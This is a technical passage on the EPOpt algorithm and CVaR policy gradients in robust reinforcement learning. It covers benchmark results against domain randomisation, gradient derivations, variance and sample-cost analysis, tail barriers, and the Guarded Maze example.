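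The results also varied a lot from run to run. On Pendulum, EPOpt's standard deviation inside the range was 38.85 points over five runs, about what four nearly perfect runs and one complete failure would produce. On Hopper it was 29.18.

On the three tasks with discrete actions, EPOpt gained almost nothing and sometimes did worse. Packer and colleagues conclude that a continuous action space is important for EPOpt's success. Another explanation is that these tasks left little room for improvement. PPO already balanced the pole every time. On MountainCar, PPO, A2C and EPOpt on PPO all scored about 84%, within a point of each other, and on Acrobot, PPO and A2C both scored about 73%. These similar scores suggest that some of the randomly drawn cars and pendulums were too heavy or too weak for any policy to reach the goal in time.

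The scores outside the range need similar caution. Each is a geometric mean of three success rates: fixed training with random testing, fixed training with extreme testing, and random training with extreme testing. In the two cases with fixed training, EPOpt again had no variation in physics to filter on. Only the third case tests a policy trained on varied physics in unfamiliar physics, and the published tables don't report its result separately. The geometric mean is also zero whenever any of the three rates is zero, as happened to PPO on Pendulum. Without Pendulum, the averages outside the range are nearly tied, at 58.0 for PPO, 58.4 for A2C and 60.2 for EPOpt on PPO. Excluding it removes most of EPOpt's advantage over PPO and eliminates A2C's lead over both.

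The clearest evidence that EPOpt helps outside the range comes from HalfCheetah. PPO and EPOpt on PPO both had success rates above 96% on the fixed version, so neither started at a disadvantage. Outside the range, EPOpt scored 53.41 and PPO scored 38.51, with standard deviations of 9.41 and 15.13. With that much variation, five runs are too few to be sure of the difference.

### EPOpt against domain randomisation

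Comparing EPOpt with domain randomisation is more informative than comparing it with a plain algorithm, because EPOpt and domain randomisation both train on varied physics. *User-Oriented Robust Reinforcement Learning* (You, Yu and colleagues, 2022) reports this comparison on six simulated robots, with PPO as the base algorithm throughout. One version of domain randomisation drew the physical parameters uniformly, and the other drew them from a bell curve. The test used 100 draws of the parameters from bell curves, which for most of the robots covered body densities from 750 to 1,250 and friction from 0.5 to 1.1. The figures are averages over six random seeds.

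| Robot | Average return: uniform | Average return: bell curve | Average return: EPOpt | Worst tenth: uniform | Worst tenth: bell curve | Worst tenth: EPOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 16.47 | 19.28 | 17.83 | −0.81 | −1.90 | −0.14 |
| Hopper | 1,768 | 1,993 | 1,455 | 442 | 593 | 664 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,428 | 2,420 | 2,555 | 1,895 | 1,957 | 2,132 |
| Humanoid | 71.32 | 72.38 | 82.30 | 8.00 | 8.55 | 10.47 |
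| Ant | 2,272 | 2,475 | 2,328 | 2,163 | 2,133 | 2,192 |
| Walker | 1,159 | 1,145 | 1,160 | 461 | 380 | 360 |

EPOpt had the best worst-tenth score of the three methods on five of the six robots, all but the walker, but the margins were small compared with the spread between seeds. On the hopper, EPOpt scored 664 and bell-curve randomisation scored 593, with standard deviations of 496 and 367. The effect on average return was mixed. EPOpt came first on the half-cheetah and the humanoid and was level on the walker, but on the hopper its average was 27% below that of bell-curve randomisation.

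That hopper result is much less favourable than the original one, where the filter more than doubled the 10th percentile and lowered the mean by 5%. You et al. used PPO instead of TRPO, varied two parameters of the hopper instead of four, and measured the average of the worst tenth instead of a percentile. They also varied density by only 25% either side of the centre, whereas the original study varied torso mass by 50%. The narrower range could have left the filter less to correct by producing fewer difficult bodies. But every method scored low on the hopper's worst tenth, which suggests that difficult bodies were still common, so the narrower range does not fully explain the difference.

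The comparison also appeared in a paper that introduces a competing method. That method ranks environments by the policy's performance and gives the worst the most weight, with the weight falling smoothly as performance improves. EPOpt's filter instead gives the worst fraction full weight and the rest none. A parameter k sets how steeply the weight falls. At k = 0 all environments count equally. At k = 21 the worst tenth receives about 90% of the weight, so You and colleagues used that setting to approximate the worst-tenth score.

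The version of their method that is given the parameter distribution beat EPOpt on all six robots by both measures. On the ant, for instance, its return averaged 3,393 overall and 3,132 over the worst tenth. The average return corresponds to k = 0, where the method has the same objective as domain randomisation, yet it beat bell-curve randomisation on the ant by more than 900 points. Part of its advantage must therefore come from something other than emphasising bad outcomes in training. One difference is that it divides the parameter range into blocks and evaluates the policy in every block, instead of relying on random draws.

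### Robust methods in 2026

These tests are now mainly of historical interest. More recent results come from *RobustRLlib*, a software library and benchmark that Chen, Hu and colleagues released in October 2026. Its main comparison covers 14 robust methods and six standard ones on 220 altered versions of tasks in locomotion, manipulation, navigation and driving. It uses five training runs per method and a common scale on which the reference policies score 0 and 100, so its results are easier to compare than those of the older studies.

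Robust methods scored higher than standard ones on average, but both groups' scores fell as conditions moved further from those in training, and the lead shrank. It was 10.3 points for the mildest changes and 5.1 points for the most severe, where a designer would most want help. Part of the lead reflects stronger underlying algorithms. When Chen and colleagues compared each method only with its own base algorithm, the group of methods that disturb the simulator during training, which includes domain randomisation, gained 6.6 points.

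Domain randomisation remains among the strongest methods. Combined with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that stores past experience and reuses it for many updates, it came first when the physics changed and when actions took effect late. The walking and running robots trained with gravity, body shape and motor strength varying by at most 10%, but the benchmark tested them on changes of up to 40%. A method that trains against an adversary corrupting the robot's observations did better when the sensors or motor commands were disturbed.

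High performance did not guarantee safe behaviour. In a simulated drawer-opening task with a robot arm, domain randomisation with PPO performed as well as a method designed to respect safety limits, at 99.6%. But none of the PPO episodes stayed within the allowed joint strain, compared with 84% for the safety method.

Chen and colleagues cite EPOpt as related work but don't include it in their benchmark, and none of the methods they test selects whole trajectories by return. The closest is RAMU, a safe reinforcement learning method that applies a risk measure to uncertainty about the next state when it estimates future rewards and costs. It learns from all of its data and appears only in the tests on more advanced robots. Other benchmarks may include EPOpt, so its absence from this one doesn't prove that researchers have abandoned return filtering.

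EPOpt's filter is hard to combine with algorithms like SAC. It has to rank complete episodes from the current policy, while SAC learns from individual time steps, many of them recorded under older policies whose returns are weak evidence of where the current policy fails. Domain randomisation changes only the simulator, so any learning algorithm can use it.

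## Why learning from the worst fraction takes more trajectories

EPOpt's filter needs complete trajectories, and at ε = 0.1 EPOpt simulates ten for every one it learns from. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) say that sample efficiency falls by a factor of 1/ε compared with an ordinary policy gradient. They add that ε is often between 0.01 and 0.05, which makes the factor 20 to 100. The formula for the gradient of CVaR shows where this factor comes from.

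### The gradient of CVaR

Tamar and colleagues derived the formula in a few steps. Let f(r) be the probability density of a return r under the current policy, and let q be the ε-quantile. CVaR is the average of the returns below q:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\int_{-\infty}^{q} r\,f(r)\,dr .$$

A small change in the policy's weights θ has two effects on this average. It changes the density of each return below q, and it moves q itself. Differentiating gives one term for each effect:

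$$\nabla_\theta\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Bigl[\int_{-\infty}^{q} r\,\nabla_\theta f(r)\,dr+q\,f(q)\,\nabla_\theta q\Bigr].$$

The last term is awkward, because it requires knowing how the quantile responds to the weights. But the total probability below q is ε by definition, whatever the weights are, so its derivative must be zero:

$$\int_{-\infty}^{q}\nabla_\theta f(r)\,dr+f(q)\,\nabla_\theta q=0 .$$

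Using this equation to replace the awkward term leaves

$$\nabla_\theta\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\int_{-\infty}^{q}(r-q)\,\nabla_\theta f(r)\,dr .$$

The remaining step is the one behind every policy gradient. Since ∇f equals f times ∇log f, the integral is an average over returns, and sampling can estimate it. The probability of a whole trajectory is a product of three things: the chance of drawing its environment parameters, the chances of its physical transitions, and the policy's action probabilities. Only the action probabilities depend on θ, so the rest drops out of the gradient of the logarithm. For a batch of N trajectories with estimated quantile q̂, the estimator is

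$$\hat g=\frac{1}{\varepsilon N}\sum_{i:\,R(\tau_i)\le\hat q}\bigl(R(\tau_i)-\hat q\bigr)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}).$$

Moving the weights along the inner sum, called the *score*, makes a trajectory's actions more likely. Dividing by εN averages over the kept trajectories. The factor R − q̂ is never positive, so the update makes the actions in every kept trajectory less likely, in proportion to how far its return falls below the cut-off.

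A trajectory exactly at the cut-off gets a weight of zero. This is why the movement of q no longer appears in the formula: trajectories that are just entering or leaving the worst fraction have almost no weight. In a batch of 240 at ε = 0.1, the cut-off is the 24th lowest return, so 23 trajectories determine the update and the others only help to locate the cut-off. (The derivation assumes that returns vary continuously. If many trajectories tie for the lowest return, every weight can be zero.)

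### EPOpt's step and its baseline

EPOpt gives the kept trajectories to TRPO instead of applying this estimator directly. TRPO scales each step to move the policy a set distance, so multiplying the gradient by a constant makes no difference, but the choice of baseline still matters.

Rajeswaran and colleagues cite Tamar and colleagues for the claim that the gradient is biased without a baseline. The original paper does prove this, but its derivation is more specific. Any constant baseline gives the right gradient for an average return, whereas CVaR requires one particular constant, the quantile. Putting another constant b in its place changes the expected estimate to

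$$\nabla_\theta\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon+\frac{b-q}{\varepsilon}\,f(q)\,\nabla_\theta q .$$

If b is below q, the extra term pushes towards a lower quantile, the opposite of the method's aim. Without a baseline, b = 0, which is far below q when returns are large and positive. This is consistent with the collapse that Rajeswaran and colleagues saw when they removed the baseline. But their baseline should lie near the average return of the kept trajectories, which is also below q, so it causes a milder form of the same error.

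The bell-curve example from the account of EPOpt's baseline gives an idea of the size of the bias. The only weight in that example is the mean return, and the true gradient is always 1. With the average kept return as the baseline, the expected estimate is 0.36 at ε = 0.5 and 0.17 at ε = 0.1. It is too small but always has the right sign, and TRPO's scaling would correct the size. In a neural network with thousands of weights, the extra term can also change the direction of the step, because the changes that raise CVaR fastest need not be those that raise the quantile fastest. EPOpt's baseline also varies over the episode, so this example, which uses a constant baseline, is only a guide.

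### How noise grows as ε shrinks

Even with the right baseline, few trajectories contribute to the gradient estimate. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) define the *effective sample size* as the number of trajectories in a batch that make a nonzero contribution. For CVaR, it is εN on average. They use it to calculate the *relative variance* of the gradient estimate, which is the estimate's variance divided by the squared length of the true gradient.

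Write Y for a kept trajectory's contribution, R − q times its score. The estimator averages Y/ε over trajectories in the worst fraction and zero over the rest. Squaring Y/ε gives a factor of 1/ε², but only a fraction ε of trajectories has a nonzero value, so a single factor of 1/ε remains:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat g)}{\lVert\nabla_\theta\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon\rVert^2}=\frac{1}{\varepsilon N}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\lVert Y\rVert^2\mid R\le q\bigr]}{\bigl\lVert\mathbb{E}[Y\mid R\le q]\bigr\rVert^2}-\frac{1}{N}.$$

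This calculation treats the quantile as known. The middle fraction measures how much the kept trajectories differ in the direction they would move the weights. It is at least 1, so the relative variance is at least (1 − ε)/(εN) for every policy. If this fraction stays bounded as ε shrinks, the relative variance grows as 1/ε.

In the bell-curve example, the disagreement can be calculated exactly. It is 3 at ε = 1 with the mean as the baseline, 2.39 at ε = 0.1 and 2.21 at ε = 0.01. The table shows the effect on a batch of 240.

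| ε | Average number in the worst fraction | Typical error, relative to the gradient | Batch needed for a 9% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 9% | 240 |
| 0.1 | 24 | 31% | about 2,750 |
| 0.01 | 2.4 | 96% | about 26,400 |

The batch has to grow slightly more than in proportion to 1/ε. At ε = 0.01, the error is about as large as the gradient, so a single update may move the weight in the wrong direction. A neural network's gradient is usually much noisier than in this one-weight example, but a small ε should require a similar relative increase in batch size if the variation in gradients among kept trajectories doesn't change much.

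A better estimator would not remove the 1/ε factor in general. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) studies CVaR for convex losses, which have no misleading local optima. It gives a method that needs about 1/ε times as many gradient evaluations as minimising the average loss to the same accuracy, and proves that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. Training a neural network policy isn't a convex problem, so the theorem doesn't apply directly, but there is little reason to expect this harder problem to need fewer gradient evaluations. The practical ways around the limit change the problem, for example by drawing hard environments more often.

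Tangri and Calliess's method, Canary, estimates the mean and variance of the total cost over the whole batch, rather than relying on the worst fraction, and uses them to limit the probability of a high cost. On IcyLake, a small grid world where each visit to an icy tile adds to the cost, the relative variance of a CVaR method grew as ε shrank, while Canary's stayed flat. With an allowed violation probability of 0.02, Canary met the limit in 87% of 30 training runs and the CVaR method in 53%. But a bound based only on mean and variance is conservative, because it has to hold for the worst distribution that fits them. Canary's average reward was 0.67, against 0.93 for the CVaR method.

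### Estimating the cut-off from the same batch

The calculation above assumes the quantile is known, but EPOpt estimates it from the same batch it filters. The share of a batch that falls below the true quantile has a standard deviation of √(ε(1 − ε)/N). With N = 240 trajectories and ε = 0.1, the standard deviation is 1.9 percentage points, so the estimated cut-off typically lies between the true 8th and 12th percentiles. At ε = 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.64 points, nearly two thirds of ε itself.

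How far this moves the cut-off return depends on how close together the returns near it are. On the hopper, they can be far apart. In tests of the final ε = 0.1 policy, the 5th percentile was 1,618 and the 10th was 2,848, so a shift of two percentage points could move the cut-off by several hundred. Each kept trajectory's weight in the CVaR estimator would shift by the same amount.

The estimated quantile also makes the gradient biased, even with the correct form of baseline. Tamar and colleagues proved that this bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. In the proof, they divide the error in the quantile by ε, which turns the standard deviation above into √((1 − ε)/(εN)), so the bias also depends on the number of kept trajectories. Their guarantee that training converges requires the batch size to keep growing, though very slowly. EPOpt's batch stays at 240, so the guarantee doesn't apply to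 it.

Levy and colleagues proved that batch estimates of the CVaR value, as distinct from its gradient, make the worst fraction look better on average than it is. This bias is often small, and in their image-classification experiments it was negligible even in batches of ten.

Even when the CVaR estimate has little bias, a single batch can be far off. In the invented driving example, fast driving returns 3,000 in 99 episodes out of 100 and −200,000 in the other. At ε = 0.2 the true CVaR is −7,150, and the estimates from many batches of ten average about −7,138. But about nine batches in ten contain no crash and give an estimate of 3,000, while most of the others contain one crash and give −98,500.

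One remedy is to carry the quantile estimate over from one update to the next. Prashanth (2014), in *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs*, adjusts it slightly after every episode. Restated for returns instead of costs, with ε = 0.1, the rule raises the estimate by a small step when an episode's return is above it and lowers it by nine times as much when the return is below. These adjustments balance when a tenth of returns are below the estimate. The policy has to change slowly enough for the estimate to keep up. Carrying the estimate over makes the cut-off steadier, but it produces no additional bad trajectories for the gradient, and Prashanth notes that these become rarer at more extreme risk levels.

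### What EPOpt's own run cost

When Rajeswaran and colleagues compared values of ε, they sampled 48,000 trajectories over 200 iterations for each policy. At ε = 0.1, the filter discarded 21,600 of them, or 45%, all in the second half of training.

Counting trajectories understates how much simulation is wasted on the hopper. An episode ends when the robot falls, so the filter discards the longest episodes, which take the most computation. Suppose the 24 kept episodes all end in falls after 200 steps and the other 216 last the full 1,000. The update then uses 4,800 of 220,800 simulated time steps, about 2%.

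The next table shows how many trajectories EPOpt would need to sample to keep 240 useful ones per update, as the unfiltered method does. It covers only the 100 iterations after the warm-up.

| Setting | Batch size | Trajectories simulated | Trajectories used |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 240 | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| ε = 0.1, as run | 240 | 24,000 | 2,400 |
| ε = 0.1, 240 kept per update | 2,400 | 240,000 | 24,000 |
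| ε = 0.01, 240 kept per update | 24,000 | 2,400,000 | 24,000 |

Rajeswaran and colleagues did not collect the extra trajectories, and their hopper still improved with only 24 kept trajectories per update. The policy had already learned to hop during the warm-up, so the filtered updates only had to correct it. Hard bodies were also common enough to appear in every batch. Setting ε = 0.05 left only 12 kept trajectories per update. The resulting noisier gradients could explain why it did no better than ε = 0.1, but so could ordinary variation between training runs.

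### Events too rare for the batch

Filtering is most attractive when a rare event does great damage, but it can use only the events that the simulator happens to produce. Suppose an event occurs in a fraction p of trajectories, with p no larger than ε, and always lowers the return enough to put the trajectory in the worst fraction. A batch of N contains pN such trajectories on average. The filter keeps all of them among its εN trajectories, so their share of the update rises from p to

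$$\frac{pN}{\varepsilon N}=\frac{p}{\varepsilon}.$$

A batch of N trajectories still contains pN of these trajectories on average. The chance that it contains none is (1 − p)^N, which does not depend on ε. The figures below are for a batch of 240 trajectories and ε = 0.1.

| Probability p | Average number in the batch | Share of kept trajectories, p/ε | Chance of seeing none | Batch for a 95% chance of at least one |
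|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12 | 50% | 0.0005% | 59 |
| 0.02 | 4.8 | 20% | 0.8% | 149 |
| 0.001 | 0.24 | 1% | 79% | 2,995 |

At p = 0.05, the filter works as intended. The event appears in practically every batch and makes up half of the kept trajectories, compared with a twentieth of the full batch. At p = 0.001, about 79 of the 100 filtered updates contain no example of it. EPOpt still keeps the worst tenth of each of those batches, 24 trajectories, but they went badly only because of ordinary bad luck or bodies that are ordinarily hard to control. Lowering ε to 0.01 would raise the event's average share of the kept trajectories to 10%, but the average number of examples would stay at 0.24 per batch.

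The size of a crash's penalty partly makes up for its rarity in the CVaR estimator. A crash with a penalty of 200,000 has far more weight than the other kept trajectories, so the few batches that contain one produce very large gradients. Over enough updates, these can outweigh the many small gradients that favour speed. TRPO removes much of this compensation because it scales steps to about the same size whether or not the batch contains a crash. At p = 0.001, a crash would influence roughly 21 of every 100 steps, and the other 79 would be about as large. This scaling prevents one crash from ruining the policy, but it also limits how much the policy can learn from that crash.

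### Simulated, used and updated

Papers on CVaR often put several different costs under the heading of sample efficiency. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, give two reasons for the low sample efficiency of CVaR policy gradients. The method discards most of its trajectories, and the ones it keeps are all bad, which can slow learning. The discarding raises the amount of simulation behind each update, whereas slow learning raises the number of updates. It helps to count three quantities separately:

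- *Trajectories simulated* determine the simulator's workload. Filtering multiplies this by 1/ε for a given number of kept trajectories.
- *Trajectories used* determine how noisy each gradient is, and how much work goes into computing it. Filtering a batch of fixed size makes the gradient cheaper to compute but noisier.
- *Updates needed* determine how many times the policy has to change before it performs well. Each update has to wait for the previous one, so extra processors can't run them all at once.

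Greenberg and colleagues' 2022 paper adapts a convergence bound that limits the expected squared length of the CVaR gradient, which is zero when no small change to the policy would improve the objective. One term is inversely proportional to the number of updates. The other, the noise term, is inversely proportional to εN, the number of trajectories kept per update. The 1/ε penalty therefore applies to the noise and not directly to the number of updates. In this bound, more updates with the same small batch do not remove the noise term.

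Suppose the budget is 240,000 simulated trajectories at ε = 0.1. Batches of 2,400 give the policy 100 updates based on 240 kept trajectories each, while batches of 240 give it 1,000 updates based on 24 each. Both plans use 24,000 trajectories for learning, so a report that gives only the total would hide the difference between them. The first plan could finish much sooner if many simulators can run in parallel. The second allows more corrections, but each is based on a noisier gradient and a less certain cut-off.

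## When the worst trajectories teach nothing

A larger batch makes the CVaR gradient less noisy, but this helps only if the worst trajectories contain information about how to do better. They may not, because they all have the same return, include no example of the better strategy, or come from environments that no policy can master.

### Ties at the bottom of the batch

In the CVaR estimator, each kept trajectory's weight is its return minus the ε-quantile. If all the worst returns are equal, the quantile equals them, so every weight is zero. In a hypothetical maze, each step subtracts one point, up to 32 points, and reaching the goal earns a reward. With ten episodes and ε = 0.2, the ε-quantile is the second-lowest return.

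| Batch | Returns, lowest first | Cut-off | Weights of kept episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five failures | −32, −32, −32, −32, −32, 1, 2, 3, 9, 11 | −32 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| One failure | −32, −20, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 8, 9, 11 | −20 | −12, 0 |

In the first batch, half the episodes reach the goal, but the filter excludes them. The other half have zero weight, so the gradient is zero and the policy does not change. In the second batch, the update makes the failed episode's actions less likely.

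Greenberg and colleagues (2022) call this flat stretch of returns a *tail barrier*. A policy has a β-tail barrier if the worst fraction β of its returns are identical. When β is larger than ε, a small change to the weights can make failures slightly rarer, but failures still fill the whole of the worst fraction ε, so the CVaR doesn't change.

Tasks with discrete rewards are prone to such barriers, and the usual convergence proofs assume continuous returns, which rules them out. A barrier can exist before training begins. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) plots the returns of an untrained policy in a small maze. Episodes that reached neither the goal nor a risky square all had the same low return, so the bottom of the distribution was flat.

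EPOpt uses a baseline fitted to the kept trajectories instead of the quantile, but this would not restore the learning signal. If every failed episode loses one point per step for the same number of steps, the baseline can predict those losses exactly, so the weights are again zero. If the fit is slightly off, the remaining errors depend on the time step and not on how good the action was, yet TRPO would still scale the resulting update up to a step of normal size.

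The hopper largely avoids this problem because its reward includes forward speed and a bonus for every step spent upright. A hopper that falls late gets more reward than one that falls early, so the policy can learn which actions are better even from a batch where every trajectory ends in a fall.

### The Guarded Maze

Greenberg and colleagues built a test called the Guarded Maze to show how a CVaR policy gradient can fail to learn a good strategy that the policy already sometimes follows by chance. The agent starts at a random point in one corner of an 8 × 8 maze and moves left, right, up or down, with some random error in each move. It earns 16 points for reaching the goal and loses one point per step, up to 32. The episode ends after 160 steps if the agent has not reached the goal.

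The shortest route crosses a zone that has a guard in 20% of episodes. The guard deducts a random number of points, exponentially distributed with a mean of 32. A longer route avoids the zone. The guard's presence and the size of the deduction are environment parameters, so the agent can't observe them.

The agent loses an average of only 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 points by crossing the zone, less than it loses to the extra steps of the long route, so the short route has the higher average return. The long route has a much better CVaR at ε = 0.05, because the worst 5% of short-route episodes are the quarter of episodes with a guard that have the largest payments, averaging about 76 points.

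The researchers trained each policy for 250 updates on batches of 400 episodes. The table compares three of the resulting policies.

| Training method | Learned behaviour | Average return | CVaR at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | Takes the short route | 4 | −63 |
| Plain CVaR gradient | Never reaches the goal | −32 | −32 |
| CVaR gradient with gradual lowering of ε and a changed sampler | Takes the long route | 2 | −7 |

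The plain CVaR gradient did improve on the ordinary policy's CVaR, since a guaranteed loss of 32 is better than a CVaR of −63. It also learned to steer away from the guarded zone near the start, much as the successful policy did, but in the upper part of the maze it failed to continue along the long route to the goal.

The agent's training batches contained plenty of examples of the long route. At the start, about 70% of episodes reached the goal by the short route and 10% by the long one. The worst 5% of episodes included encounters with the guard that lowered their returns, so the updates made the short route less likely. Because training actions are random, the agent wandered onto the long route more often as it avoided the guarded zone. By about the 15th batch, up to half of the episodes reached the goal by the long route.

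The filter kept the worst 5% of episodes, the 20 with the lowest returns out of 400. These never included a successful long-route episode, so up to 200 of those successes went unused. Greenberg and colleagues call this *blindness to success*. The policy could learn from the updates which route to avoid, but not which one to take instead.

Learning then stopped because of a tail barrier. After about ten updates, the worst 5% of most batches consisted entirely of episodes that met no guard and never reached the goal. These all had a return of −32, so the gradient was zero, and most further changes to the policy came from the optimiser's momentum, which carries over part of earlier updates. The momentum didn't help, because those earlier updates had pushed the policy towards these failures. In the 30th batch, as many as 90% of episodes had a return of −32.

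A high return can also be due to luck, such as an unguarded short route, and a method that learned from every high return would reinforce luck too. The filter discards high returns whatever their cause, though Mead and colleagues note that some probably reflect better actions, especially early in training.

An algorithm can also become blind in this sense without discarding any trajectories. Greenberg and colleagues tried QR-DQN, which learns the distribution of returns for each action instead of only their average. When it chose actions by the lowest part of that distribution throughout training, it ended with the same −32 on both measures, even though its updates had access to the successful episodes.

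The plain CVaR gradient in these experiments was Tamar and colleagues' estimator, not EPOpt. EPOpt differs in its baseline, use of TRPO and warm-up, but its filter would have excluded the long-route episodes for the same reason.

### Why a larger batch does not help

Once a policy has a tail barrier wider than ε, learning can restart only if a batch happens to contain unusually few failures. The estimated cut-off then rises above the barrier, as in the batch with one failure above, and the failed episodes get negative weights. Theorem 1 in the 2022 paper by Greenberg and colleagues limits the chance of this happening at least once in n updates with batches of N trajectories:

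$$P(\text{escape})\;\le\; n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\varepsilon)^2}.$$

The proof first bounds the chance of an escape in a single batch. On average, a fraction β of the batch's trajectories lie on the barrier, and an escape requires this fraction to drop to about ε or less. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average strays from its expected value, gives the exponential term. If there is no escape, the gradient is zero and the policy doesn't change, so the next batch has the same small chance. Adding up the chances over n updates gives the factor n.

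In the paper's numerical example, ε is 0.05, a quarter of returns lie on the barrier, and each batch has 400 trajectories. The exponent is −2 × 400 × 0.2² = −32. Even over a million updates, the chance of escape is below one in ten million.

The batch size appears in the exponent with a minus sign, so larger batches make escape less likely. Suppose half of a policy's episodes fail with the same return and ε is 0.2. A batch of ten escapes if it contains at most one failure, which happens about 1% of the time. A batch of 100 escapes only if it contains at most 19 failures, which happens about once in seven billion batches. A larger batch estimates the quantile more accurately, but the true quantile here equals the return of the failed episodes, which is what prevents learning.

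More simulation doesn't cure blindness to success even when there are no ties. With 4,000 maze episodes per batch, the filter would keep 200 instead of 20, but these would still be the worst 5%, with the long-route episodes above the cut-off. The gradient would estimate more precisely how to avoid the guard, but it would provide no more information about the long route.

The theorem applies only after a barrier has formed, and it does not predict how often that happens. It also assumes that the baseline is the quantile and that the optimiser has no momentum. With EPOpt's batch of 240, ε = 0.1 and a barrier of 0.25, the formula would give a chance of at most 0.2% of escaping within 100 updates. This is only a rough estimate for EPOpt, because EPOpt's baseline could leave small nonzero weights.

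### Environments that no policy can master

A designer who chooses wide parameter ranges may include settings in which the task is impossible. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks where the only aim is to stay out of unsafe states. In one of its examples, a car has to brake behind another. If the road is slippery enough and the car is going fast enough, it will crash whatever the policy does.

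Such a setting, like the unavoidable deaths in the earlier medical example, leaves a strict worst-case objective unable to distinguish between policies. A further problem, noted by So and colleagues, is that an adversary can keep choosing the impossible setting during training, and the policy then gets no practice on settings it could have learned to handle.

The experiments include a form of robust adversarial reinforcement learning, in which an adversary picks the parameters at the start of each episode. On three of five tasks, it came second at mastering settings that domain randomisation could not handle. But it also failed on the most settings that domain randomisation could handle. These failures are not direct evidence that impossible settings caused them, because So and colleagues attribute them to unstable training.

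Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022) give a clearer demonstration in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*. In their Lava World, an agent on a small platform searches for a goal it cannot see. It loses one point per step for up to 20 steps, and stepping into the surrounding lava loses it 15 points and ends the episode. An adversary that may hide the goal in the lava learns to do so every time. The agent's best response is to jump into the lava immediately, because searching the platform first only loses more points. It therefore fails even when it could have reached the goal.

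The same paper reports that learning failed on the half-cheetah, the hopper and a two-legged walker when an adversary could choose how hard to push them. The adversary consistently chose pushes that made progress virtually impossible.

Neither paper tests EPOpt, whose moderate ε gives it some protection that a strict worst case lacks. The rest of this paragraph is an inference from how EPOpt's filter works. Suppose a fraction u of environments is unsolvable and always produces the lowest returns. Like the rare events discussed earlier, these environments take up u/ε of the kept trajectories. With u = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, they take up half, and the policy learns nothing useful about solvable environments from that half. Once u reaches ε, the unsolvable environments can fill the whole worst fraction, and they stay there however good the policy becomes.

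ToyLevels, a test task in So and colleagues' paper, comes very close to this limit. The agent falls down a map and has to steer around obstacles. Its starting position is easy in 90% of episodes, hard but solvable in 0.01%, and impossible in 9.99%. A batch of 240 would contain about 24 impossible starts on average, and EPOpt keeps 24 trajectories at ε = 0.1. A hard but solvable start would appear in about one batch in 42.

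Failures in that task all score −1, so ties occur again. Even if the policy succeeded at every solvable start, about half the batches would contain 24 or more failures. In those batches the quantile would be −1, and every weight in the CVaR estimator would be zero.

The effect of an unsolvable environment depends on whether the policy can change its return at all. If no action makes any difference, its trajectories add noise to the gradient but no consistent direction. If some actions make failure cheaper, the filter rewards the policy for failing cheaply, as in Lava World. That can spoil its behaviour elsewhere when the policy can't observe which environment it is in, which is EPOpt's situation. (In the formal problem that So and colleagues pose, the policy does receive the parameters.)

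Packer and colleagues' MountainCar results may be an example. Roughly 16% of episodes failed, and if most of those were unsolvable, they would have more than filled the worst tenth that EPOpt kept. In the standard version of the task, the car loses one point per step until it reaches the goal, so all the failed episodes would also have had the same return. This would explain why filtering made almost no difference there, although the researchers didn't check which cars could succeed.

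*Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (2019) offers indirect evidence from EPOpt itself. The experiment trained a hopper with varying torso sizes, using only the worst 10 of every 100 trajectories for a PPO update. EPOpt reached high rewards faster when the training range was learned along with the policy than when it was fixed and wide. The paper suggests this is because a narrower range gives less noisy gradients, though fewer unsolvable bodies could also account for it.

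Returns alone don't distinguish a hard environment from an impossible one, because both can give EPOpt's policy a low return. In a simulator without randomness, one success proves that a setting is solvable, but a failure may only mean that the policy is still poor. The methods these papers propose try to estimate which settings are solvable and direct training towards them.

### Lowering ε gradually

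The usual reply to flat tails and blindness to success is to start at ε = 1 and lower ε slowly. Luo and colleagues describe this as curriculum learning, because the policy faces the full difficulty of the risk-averse objective only later. Greenberg and colleagues use the schedule

$$\varepsilon_m=\max\Bigl(\varepsilon,\;1-(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{m}{0.8\,M}\Bigr),$$

where m is the current update and M the total number of updates. In the Guarded Maze, the tail fraction falls from 1 to 0.525 by update 100 and reaches its target of 0.05 at update 200. The last 50 updates use the target value, which gives the policy a fixed objective to converge on.

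A barrier can stop the policy from learning only if it is wider than the current tail fraction. Early in training, the tail fraction is large enough to include successes as well as failures. Because their returns differ, the gradient is not zero, and the policy can learn from the long-route episodes.

But in the maze, gradually lowering ε still failed by itself, because the policy learned the short route. At ε = 1 the objective is the average return, which the short route maximises. Based on the average returns in the table above, and ignoring variation within each route apart from the guard's charge, the long route should become the better choice once ε falls below about 0.76, which happens after roughly 50 updates. By then, the policy may already have settled on the short route. Greenberg and colleagues found that a small enough ε may teach the policy to avoid the short route again, but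 by then it no longer samples the long one.

The successful run in the table combined the same schedule with a sampler that made guards more common and increased the penalty for them during training. This kept the short route unattractive while ε was still large.

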